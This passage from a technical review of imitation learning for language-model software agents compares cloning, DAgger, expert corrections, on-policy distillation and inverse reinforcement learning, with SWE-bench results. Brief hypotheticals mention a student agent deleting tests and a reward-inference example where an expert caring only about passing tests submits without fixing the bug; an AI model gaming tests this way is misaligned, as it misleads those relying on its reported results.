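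Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on these guarantees for every set of policies, including when the expert samples its actions. Interaction can still help on particular problems, and they construct some. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but its second is a simple correction that works after any first action. A cloned student has to learn the pattern, while a student that can query the expert can ignore it and learn the correction. They describe the example as somewhat contrived, though an agent that can undo a clumsy first edit is in a similar position.

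Foster and colleagues gave each student the same network architecture as its expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the runs from 50 to 500 steps didn't noticeably increase the student's shortfall. But when a small transformer had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, its shortfall grew with the length of the sequence, even with the same number of demonstrations. They attribute this to the task, because the expert's weights suggested that longer sequences needed a more complicated policy. The same is probably true of agents, since a 50-turn repair usually takes more skill than a 5-turn one.

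Swamy's *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026) argues instead that interaction is necessary to prevent compounding errors. Limited data, imperfect optimization and missing information can all lead an agent into situations its training data doesn't cover, and Swamy proves limits on how well offline methods can prevent the resulting errors. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because Foster and colleagues assume that the student can represent the expert and that training finds a suitable policy, while Swamy is mostly concerned with what happens when those assumptions fail.

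### An expert the student can't copy

Zhang and colleagues, whose proof about single decisions appeared earlier, also tested whether realizability matters for language models. They trained students on experts that the students could represent and on experts that they couldn't, using three sets of mathematics tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and DeepScaleR contains harder questions, with competition problems among the tests.

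| Task | Student before training | Realizable expert | Other source of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The same model after GRPO | The dataset's own solutions |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, already fine-tuned on reasoning examples | The same model after GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scores over 95% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The same model after GRPO | None |

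To create the realizable expert, Zhang and colleagues trained the base model with GRPO, using a verifier to check its answers. They then trained the original base model to imitate this expert, either by SFT on the expert's solutions or by on-policy distillation. Because both models have the same architecture, some setting of the student's weights must reproduce the expert.

SFT matched the expert on all three tasks. On-policy distillation, in which the expert scores the student's own attempts, was no more accurate and no faster. SFT also needed far fewer samples than the reinforcement learning that had produced the expert. But when the solutions came from the other source, SFT fell well short on both Countdown and GSM8K.

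This is good evidence that SFT can copy some experts fully, but weaker evidence that realizability explains the difference in outcomes, because the sources also differed in other ways. A model after GRPO still writes much like its base model, especially since the training included a small penalty for moving away from it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is both larger and less familiar to the student. Countdown's own solutions presumably give the equation without the search that led to it, which would add the problem of missing reasoning. A better test would use an expert with the student's architecture but a very different style, so that the student could represent the expert without already being close to it.

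There is also no direct comparison of SFT and on-policy distillation on the two sources where SFT did badly. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that on-policy distillation does better with a stronger expert.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

The single-decision proof in the same work shows how a fixed dataset can fail even when the student could do the task perfectly. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives the first, which is correct but which the student can't produce. The student can produce the other two, but only one of them is correct, and the expert gives it on average once in 1,000 demonstrations. After 1,000 demonstrations of this question, there is a 37% chance that this second correct answer hasn't appeared. In that case the student has to guess between the two answers it can produce, so overall it's wrong about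 18% of the time.

In general, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy the student can represent, and let

$$C_e = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_e(y \mid x)}$$

be the largest ratio between the probabilities that $\pi^*$ and the expert give to the same response. It is 1,000 in the example, and 1 if the expert is realizable and $\pi^*$ is the expert itself. For any offline method with $N$ demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues prove that there are problems on which the student's error rate is at least of the order of

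$$\min\left\{1, \frac{C_e \log |\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

so a student that needs solutions the expert rarely gives may need an enormous number of demonstrations. In the bug-fixing example, these would be the slow repairs with print statements, which the fast expert almost never writes.

Access to the expert's probabilities can remove the difficulty. In the three-answer example, the student could tell which of its two available answers is correct by trying both and learning that the expert gives one a probability of 0.1% and the other zero. But the student only gets scores for answers it tries, so the base model needs to produce good responses at least occasionally.

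The expert's scores also need to favour the right things. Zhang and colleagues divide the score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \alpha r + h + b$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\alpha$ is its weight in the score, $h$ covers everything else the expert prefers, such as brevity, and $b$ is the same for every answer to a given question. If training brings the student within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable score, and the expected value of $h$ is at most $\delta$ higher for such a student than for $\pi^*$, then the student's expected reward is at most $(\epsilon + \delta)/\alpha$ below that of $\pi^*$.

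They illustrate this with throws at a flat surface, where a throw succeeds if it lands above the horizontal axis. The expert aims at the point (−2, 2). One student can aim only along the vertical axis, so its closest match to the expert is (0, 2), where it succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another can aim only along the diagonal through (1, 1), so its closest match is (0, 0), where it succeeds half the time. Neither student can match the expert's aim exactly, but the first loses only the horizontal part, which has no effect on success.

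A stronger expert may therefore be a worse choice than one whose preferences suit the student. Zhang and colleagues distilled two models with 7 billion weights separately into the same 1.5B student and tested it on the AIME mathematics competition. The student's score rose from 25.0% to 27.1% with R1-Distill-7B as the expert, and to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Their estimate of the bound was lower for Skywork, as the theory predicts. But they calculated it from checkpoints of the finished runs and their rewards, so it wouldn't have helped anyone choose an expert in advance.

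### What changes over fifty tool calls

Zhang and colleagues' experiments didn't include tool output arriving halfway through an answer or require the student to continue from a broken repository, so they don't show whether SFT would match a realizable expert over fifty tool calls. Foster and colleagues' theory covers many turns and suggests that SFT could, given enough demonstrations. But agents usually learn from a much larger model or a person, and such experts are unlikely to be realizable.

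In that case, known as misspecification, the length of the task matters again. Suppose even the best available student departs from the expert on 1% of the expert's turns. More demonstrations can't remove these errors. For cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a bound with a term of $RH$ times this error rate, and say this bound can't be improved in general. With 50 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the term is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of success. The usual SFT loss has a guarantee without the factor of $H$, but only if some available policy has a distribution over whole runs close to the expert's. That is harder to satisfy on long tasks, since every turn adds to the mismatch.

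*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that, under misspecification, the error of a policy trained by next-token prediction can exceed that of the best available policy by a factor that grows with $H$. The paper concludes that no efficient algorithm is likely to do substantially better in the worst case, but leaves open whether some interactive methods could.

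These results measure error as the distance between the student's outputs and the expert's, which can exaggerate the practical loss. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a student distilled from it that is more than 80 times smaller. Their distributions of answer lengths differed by 30%, and the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but their AIME scores differed by only 5.5 points.

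If only the score matters, the student could aim to match the expert's results without copying its habits, such as which of several good fixes it usually chooses. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies students that instead learn the value of each action, which is the total reward expected if the student takes that action and the expert then finishes the task.

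Their algorithm, OVI, trains the student one turn at a time. The student acts up to that turn, and the expert supplies the action it would take there. Without using rewards, OVI searches for a value function that scores the expert's actions as far above the student's as possible. It then makes the student more likely to take high-scoring actions, and repeats the process. Viano and colleagues prove that this works if the student can represent the expert's value function, even if it can't represent the expert's policy.

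They also prove that this requires interaction. Even with two turns and only two candidate value functions, the number of demonstrations an offline method needs can grow with the number of possible states. Knowing the reward isn't enough either. Joshi and colleagues had shown that a simple rule for correctness is sufficient for single answers, but with two turns the student must also learn which first action leads to a good second state, which it can't learn from the reward alone.

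Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert networks had 64 units in each layer, and the students had between 2 and 64. Behavioural cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units but got worse as the student shrank, while OVI still did well with 2. So, at least on these tasks, corrections from the expert didn't make up for the student being too small to copy it. These results may not carry over to language models, and OVI's guarantee allows the number of expert queries to grow with the fifth power of $H$.

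### Forgetting and weak generalisation

SFT can also make the student worse at things it could already do. An agent trained on thousands of Python repairs might become less reliable at following unusual instructions. The expert would not lose that skill, so the gap between them would widen on any task that needs it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after SFT and after reinforcement learning. They trained a 3B model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of training settings, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and programming. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, SFT had lowered the benchmark scores more. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

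The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence low because it selects among answers the model already gives, while SFT moves the model towards whatever the demonstrations contain.

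The choice of demonstrations therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to copy a model already trained with reinforcement learning, SFT caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the image experiment, they could identify the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting.

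Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when training on GSM8K. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5 points after SFT on the realizable expert's solutions, but by more than 2 points after SFT on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's. They also tested generalisation by training Countdown students on numbers up to 100, then giving them inputs up to 125 and targets up to 300. Students of the realizable expert did about as well as the expert, while students trained on the dataset's own solutions did much worse. Either realizability or closeness to the base model could explain both results.

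Some tokens seem to cause most of the forgetting during fine-tuning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces it to tokens where the model confidently predicts one thing and the demonstration shows another. For instance, the model might give `grep` a very high probability as the next command when the expert uses a different search tool. Forgetting nearly disappeared on the paper's benchmarks when the loss was removed on tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave the expert's token. But some of those tokens may be what the model needs to learn from the expert, so masking them could also slow learning.

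Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training. Training on them in their original order caused substantially more forgetting than training in a shuffled order. Since the examples were the same, the extra forgetting came from how the data drifted as the model changed. Mixing earlier successes back in during reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting, and the model could solve a wider range of problems.

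Developers use similar replay methods with SFT. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained on 33,000 multi-turn web-search trajectories, plus a small amount of data from other tasks to preserve skills such as running code. For Jupiter-N, a model based on Nemotron 3 Super, developers mixed in some of the base model's original training data and new text that the base model had generated (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replaying the model's own high-scoring answers to old prompts reduced forgetting, but replaying its low-scoring answers worked less well than ordinary replay.

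## How much does it help to let the expert correct the student?

On software tasks, students trained with the expert's corrections have scored about three to six points higher on SWE-bench Verified than students trained by cloning alone, but still well below the expert. The corrections show the student how to recover from its own mistakes, which the expert's own runs don't.

### Three procedures

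DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the 2011 algorithm of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. Li and colleagues adapt it to language model agents:

1. Set $\beta$, the probability that the expert takes any given turn, to 1.
2. Run the agent on a batch of tasks. On every turn, ask the expert what it would do and save the answer as a label. Carry out the expert's action with probability $\beta$, and otherwise carry out the student's.
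3. Train the student with the SFT loss to predict the expert's label in every state.
4. Lower $\beta$ and repeat with the updated student.

Suppose that on turn 6 the student breaks the file that the whole library imports. The expert labels turn 6 with the action it would have taken, but the student's bad edit still goes ahead. On turn 7 the expert sees two hundred errors, and its label is presumably to restore the file, which gives the student an example of recovery.

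Li and colleagues ran five rounds of 512 tasks, with $\beta$ at 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the expert took most of the turns even in the last round. They also tested a variant named after an older algorithm, AggreVaTe, in which the student takes up to 40 turns and the expert finishes the run. In this variant too, the expert labels every state, including those from the student's turns.

On-policy expert corrections, from Lauffer and colleagues, also have the expert finish what the student started, but use only what the expert actually did:

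1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student act until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format and let the expert finish. Nothing in the prompt tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Run the tests and keep the trajectory only if the final patch passes. Discard runs that the student submitted before the switch.
5. Train on the expert's turns and mask the student's.

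In one example, the student spends 29 turns on a bug in a tool that checks YAML files, repeatedly reading the same three source files in chunks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then takes over, reads the last two chunks of one file, writes a script that reproduces the bug, and fixes it.

On-policy distillation leaves the student in control throughout. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the usual version:

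1. Let the student produce a whole run, or part of one.
2. Have the expert read it and return the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
3. Score each token by $\log \pi_e - \log \pi_\theta$. The average of this score over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL.
4. Use the scores as advantages in reinforcement learning.

The earlier student was equally likely to run the test, search the code or delete the test. If each action is one token, deleting the test scores $\log(0.01/0.333) = -3.5$ and each of the other two actions scores +0.4, so the student soon stops deleting tests. But if it had never tried searching the code, it would have no score for that action, though it could still learn the action from a DAgger label.

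### The same objective with different choices

Li and colleagues write all these methods as one objective, leaving aside an optional penalty for changing the student too much:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\left[\, w(s,a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

$p_s$ determines which states the student trains on, $p_a$ determines whose actions it trains on, and $w$ is the weight on each action. Each update treats all three as fixed.

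| Method | Who led the agent to the state | Whose action the student trains on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert | Expert's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student's | Advantage from the reward |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's | $\log \pi_e - \log \pi_\theta$ |
| DAgger | Both, turn by turn | Expert's | 1 |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student, then expert | Expert's | 1 |

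On-policy expert corrections can be written in the same form as the AggreVaTe-style variant, except that the weight is 0 on the student's turns and on every turn of a run that fails the tests.

DAgger changes only the states that SFT trains on. It should therefore help with covariate shift, but it doesn't specifically help when the student can't represent the expert, because the student still has to copy the expert's actions. On-policy distillation changes the states and also replaces forward KL with reverse KL, so a small student can concentrate on one of the expert's behaviours that it can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues expect online training to help most when the student can't represent the expert.

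### What the expert has to provide

For a run of 50 turns, DAgger needs 50 actions from the expert, whether or not the environment carries them out. With on-policy expert corrections, the expert takes over from the student on turn 15 on average, so it writes about 35 turns. In on-policy distillation, the expert only processes text the student has already written. This takes a single pass and far less compute than generating text, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for the run to end.

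This saving is available only if the trainer can read the expert's probabilities, whereas DAgger and on-policy expert corrections need only text. (Distillation from a text-only expert is possible with a discriminator in place of the probabilities.)

Tests are easiest to use with on-policy expert corrections, because the expert continues each run to a final patch and the trainer can discard the runs that fail. A DAgger label on a student's turn is harder to check because the environment never executes it. Li and colleagues filtered out only the runs that didn't end in a valid submission.

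Taking over from a stuck agent would also suit a human expert better than writing 50 labels, many for actions that are never carried out. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using people in this way but tested only models as experts.

### Covariate shift in software agents

Two groups have measured how far software agents drift from their experts. Lauffer and colleagues took two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, that had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by cloning. They chose ten tasks, generated 50 runs with each model, and used an embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. They fitted a Gaussian to each model's embedded histories at a given turn and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's Gaussian and the expert's, which grows when their averages or spreads differ.

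The distance dipped slightly over the first ten turns, then rose sharply until about turn 30 and more slowly after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low, so the rise isn't just noise that builds up in long histories. But an embedding also reflects harmless differences, such as different wording in the student's explanations, and ten tasks is a small sample.

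At several points in training, Li and colleagues had their 4B student attempt 100 tasks and measured how far its actions diverged from the expert's, using reverse KL, in the states it reached. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. They attribute the rise under SFT to covariate shift. Overfitting could also contribute, because the SFT data contained only 684 trajectories.

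### How much of the gap DAgger closed

Li and colleagues trained two students, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B, on 2,338 SWE-Gym tasks, with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as the expert. They tested the students on 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 34 failed to build.

They don't give the expert's score, but two other groups have measured it with the same scaffold, OpenHands, and the same limit of 100 turns. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025) reports 51.9% on 484 tasks, after the company added code to repair the model's badly formatted tool calls. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, got 43.8% on all 500 tasks. The shares below use both figures and measure the gap from the untrained student's score.

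| Training | 4B score | Share of gap closed | 8B score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | – | 7.7% | – |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 1% | 8.2% | 1% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 29–36% | 23.4% | 36–43% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 30–37% | 26.2% | 42–51% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 33–41% | 27.3% | 44–54% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 40–49% | 29.8% | 50–61% |

Both of the expert's scores may be too high for this purpose, because they come from runs with twice the context length that Li and colleagues allowed. Results from their own set-up provide a rough check. The expert solved 684 of the 2,338 training tasks (29%) when collecting data for SFT. On 100 SWE-Gym tasks held out from training, DAgger raised the 4B student's score from 5% to 17% and the 8B student's from 2% to 19%. If the expert also solved 29% of the held-out tasks, DAgger would have closed about half the gap for the smaller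 student and about 60% for the larger one, near the upper end of the ranges in the table.

DAgger beats SFT by 4.4 points for the 4B student and 6.4 points for the 8B student. With 466 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is almost 3 points if the runs are independent, so the 4B result isn't conclusive by itself. DAgger beats on-policy distillation by less, 3.9 points for the 4B student and 3.6 for the 8B.

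Better coverage of states may also not explain the whole lead. The SFT student saw only runs that passed the tests, which favours easy tasks. The DAgger student also had labels from failed runs on hard tasks, and up to 2,560 runs in total. Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of effective training samples. On a subset of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the 4B student reached 26% with DAgger at the largest budget, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. The lead is therefore not simply due to more data, but the difference in tasks might still contribute to it.

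The table gives very little evidence of how much a model can learn from a verifier through reinforcement learning. The GRPO baseline is weak because it trained on only 293 tasks, selected for moderate difficulty, and made three passes over them.

More demonstrations can also help a lot without any corrections. Nebius trained a student with 30 billion weights on 32,161 passing trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, 47 times as many as the SFT baseline here used. The student's score rose from 25.2% to 49.7%, closing 62% of the gap to the expert's 64.7%. The student was much larger, so the comparison with DAgger isn't direct. Zheng and colleagues got only 36.8% when they trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B student on the same trajectories. No one has published a test of whether DAgger would keep its lead over SFT at that scale.

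### What the corrected students did better

Cloning alone had already taught the students to submit a patch in almost every run. The 4B model did so in 52.1% of its runs before fine-tuning, 97.6% after SFT and 97.9% after DAgger. DAgger's extra successes must therefore come from better patches.

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a main cause to each failure. Among the student's submitted patches that didn't solve the task, 20.3% had syntax or runtime errors after SFT, compared with 15.9% after DAgger. The share that changed the wrong file fell from 23.8% to 19.7%, and was lowest with the AggreVaTe-style variant, at 15.7%. Most of the remaining failures were plausible patches in the right place that didn't fix the bug.

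They also classify the runs that ended without a patch. Repetitive loops account for 44.3% of these after on-policy distillation, and running out of context accounts for 57.5% after DAgger. But those percentages describe about seven and ten runs, too few to show that the methods fail differently.

### Handing over partway through

Lauffer and colleagues tested on-policy expert corrections from a harder starting point, because their students had already learned from the expert by cloning. The 32B student had trained on 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories and scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

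| Further training of the 32B student | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The 39.0% is 4.6 points above the result with 2,000 expert trajectories alone, a relative gain of 13%. In the 7B setting, where a cloned 32B model served as the expert, the relative gain was 14%. The 7B student reached only 20.8%, so its absolute gain was between two and three points.

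Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the SWE-smith comparison, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 63.2% for it with the SWE-agent scaffold and extra tools. Depending on which score is used, another 3,000 expert trajectories closed 15–18% of the remaining gap to Claude, while a mixture of nearly the same size that included corrections closed 28–33%. These shares are lower than DAgger's partly because the starting score already included the easy gains from cloning.

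Corrections worked best when mixed with complete expert runs. A student trained only on corrections might see too few good openings, since the expert often takes over after the search for the bug has ended. Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late handovers. Each group had 372 corrections and the same number of expert trajectories. The score was 31.0% when the expert took over within the first seven turns, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. Later handovers should help more if covariate shift is the problem, but the largest difference is eight tasks out of 500.

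As with DAgger, the gain came from better patches rather than more submissions. The 32B student submitted a patch in 82.4% of its runs after extra cloning and in 81.9% after the best mixture with corrections.

### Why the student's own successes can hurt

Lauffer and colleagues also tried training the student on runs in which it succeeded by itself, which would be cheaper than using an expert. They kept only runs that passed the tests and filtered out repetitive ones. This did little for the 7B student and made the 32B student much worse. When they unmasked the student's opening turns in the corrected trajectories and trained on those as well, the 32B student's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to where it started, and the 7B student's score didn't change.

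Filtering out repetitive runs mattered even more in the 7B setting than in the 32B one. The filter removed 8.5% of the passing runs in the 7B setting. Repetitive runs can pass because some tasks are so easy that an agent can waste dozens of turns and still solve them. Training on the unfiltered runs lowered the SWE-bench Lite score from 13.3% to 11%, while training on the filtered runs raised it to 17%.

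When Thinking Machines Lab used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own answers to ordinary chat prompts, the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. In principle these samples should teach the model nothing, because on average they match what it already does. Thinking Machines Lab suggest that each finite batch is slightly unrepresentative, so the first update changes the model a little. The remaining samples, which came from the original model, then no longer match the updated one, and errors accumulate as they do in ordinary cloning. On-policy distillation avoids this by generating new samples after each update and scoring them against a fixed expert.

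### Distillation on single answers

The best results for on-policy distillation are on single-turn mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts, after which it scored 60% on the AIME 2024 competition. The lab then applied on-policy distillation, for which Qwen3-8B proved a slightly better expert than the larger Qwen3 model originally planned. The student reached 70% after about 150 updates.

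They estimate that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to match distillation. On that estimate, distillation uses 9 times less compute than SFT if the demonstrations already exist, and 30 times less if the expert has to write them. Both ratios depend on extending the SFT curve well beyond the data. In a comparison by the Qwen team that didn't require such an estimate, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

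In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model back into the one it started from. Distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning. This shows that a student learns in far fewer updates when an expert already exists, but it doesn't show that distillation works better than cloning, because Zhang and colleagues found that SFT copies this kind of expert just as well.

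A higher-scoring expert isn't always useful. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), on-policy distillation succeeds only when the expert and student have compatible ways of thinking and the expert offers abilities the student didn't encounter in training.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as arithmetic. The expert gives low token scores to the phrases where the student goes wrong, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the reasoning before it. This helps on a single question because it locates the mistake. In a software run, however, the student may take thirty more turns after a mistake, and sensible-looking actions in the wrong file could all score well.

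### Distillation over many turns

Reports from 2026 agree that on-policy distillation works less well for agents. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the expert's perplexity on the student's tokens, which is higher when the expert gives those tokens lower probability. Perplexity rose from turn to turn and fell only slightly between 100 and 200 training steps. They conclude that the student produces histories unlike any the expert would produce, and that the expert's probabilities are a poor guide in those histories. *TCOD* (2026) similarly finds that the KL divergence between student and expert grows with each turn in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

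*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) found no steady worsening from turn to turn in simulated customer-service tasks. Within each turn, the expert's signal was most useful near the start of the response and then faded, and it broke down after the student's first wrong action. These findings may be compatible with average damage that rises with the turn number. If the damage starts with the first error, and more runs contain an error by turn 20 than by turn 5, the average will rise even though error-free runs don't get worse.

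A large disagreement between the expert and the student late in a run is therefore hard to interpret. *ATOD* (2026) points out that both models are by then reading a history that may contain the student's errors, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much the student has to learn there. It weights each turn by the student's uncertainty as well as by the disagreement. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) also argues against treating all turns equally, and selects when to apply the expert's signal and how much to trust it. *TCOD* starts training on short stretches of a run and lengthens them as the student improves.

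Other researchers let the expert take some of the turns, which brings distillation close to DAgger. In the experiments that measured perplexity, the probability that the expert acts starts at 1 and falls to zero over the first 80% of training. The training loss is reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the expert's. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the expert and students of 0.6B to 4B, the average relative improvement in success rate over ordinary on-policy distillation was 25.5% across ALFWorld, simulated science experiments and simulated shopping. The smallest student improved the most, by 32.8%.

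The timing of a correction can matter more than its frequency. In *UOPD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an unmodified student attempt ALFWorld tasks, replaced one of its actions with the expert's, then let it continue. With no help, the student succeeded about 14% of the time. One correction at a random turn raised this to 16%, while one at a turn where the expert had low confidence in the student's action raised it to 26%. Neither model was learning during this test, so the difference came entirely from the correction leaving the student in a better state. Their training method therefore has the expert step in on the most uncertain turns. DAgger, by contrast, uses as many labels on turns where the student was doing fine, so choosing turns this way might reduce the number of labels it needs for software agents too.

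### Distillation without a separate expert

The expert in on-policy distillation can be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the expert on chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose further, to 41%.

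This addresses the forgetting that SFT causes, and it suits on-policy distillation well because the expert is an earlier version of the student. The two share an architecture, so the student can represent the expert's policy, and the student could recently do everything the expert can. For the same reason, the method can't take the student beyond what the earlier version could do. The evidence comes from single answers. The same method might restore an agent's lost habit of running tests before submitting, but the earlier version would have to score whole trajectories, with the difficulties described above.

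A model can also act as its own expert if the expert copy gets information that the student lacks. *UOPD* mentions methods in which privileged context changes the expert's scores. For the date bug, the expert copy might have the accepted patch in its prompt. It could then recognise a wrong file at once, without being a stronger model. But it would also favour going straight to the faulty lines, and a student that copied this would guess the location when it should search for it.

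## How can a reward be inferred from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from the expert's demonstrations and trains the student on it, so unlike DAgger, it needs nothing more from the expert. On household tasks in a text game, IRL raised a small agent's success rate to 87%, compared with 63% for SFT and 91% for the expert. On single-turn questions, IRL has clearly beaten SFT on some tasks but done worse on others.

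### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of finding a reward under which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal. There are always many such rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, but described this as a heuristic.

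Suppose an expert always runs the tests before submitting a fix. A reward for repairing the bug, for passing the tests or just for running them would explain this. More demonstrations in similar repositories won't show which reward is correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity when the expert's choices are partly random. A repository whose tests miss the bug would help, because an expert who only cared about passing the tests could submit without fixing anything.

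In long tasks, demonstrations alone also can't show which turn deserves the credit. If a reward fits the expert, so does a version that adds one point when the agent opens the faulty file and subtracts one point on the next turn, whatever the agent does. The total for the run stays the same, so the best policy does too.

The student may not need the true reward, however. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a coding agent, these might be the number of tests passed, lines changed and turns used. If the student's averages match the expert's on all three, the student earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. The method can therefore produce a policy about as good as the expert's without recovering the expert's reward.

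The inference also depends on how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms in effect assume that the expert is optimal apart from some noise, an assumption that is wrong in most real situations. If an expert keeps rereading a file because it has lost track of the contents, an algorithm that makes this assumption may infer that rereading is valuable.

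### From probabilities to reward differences

For language models, the usual assumption is that the expert maximises its reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model after SFT:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the solution:

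$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange to get $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

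IRL runs the formula backwards. Say there are two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 50%, and the expert picks A 75% of the time. The expert's odds are 3 to 1, so

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \ln 3 \approx 1.10\beta$$

Rewards of $1.10\beta$ and 0 fit the demonstrations, and so do $101.10\beta$ and $100\beta$, because adding a constant to both rewards multiplies the numerators and $Z$ by the same factor. Only the difference between the two rewards, $1.10\beta$, affects the fit, and its size depends on the chosen value of $\beta$.

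The inferred reward also depends on the reference. If the reference had picked A 90% of the time, its odds would have been 9 to 1, and the inferred reward difference for the same expert would be $\beta \ln(3/9) = -1.10\beta$. A would then have the lower reward, even though the expert still picks it 75% of the time.

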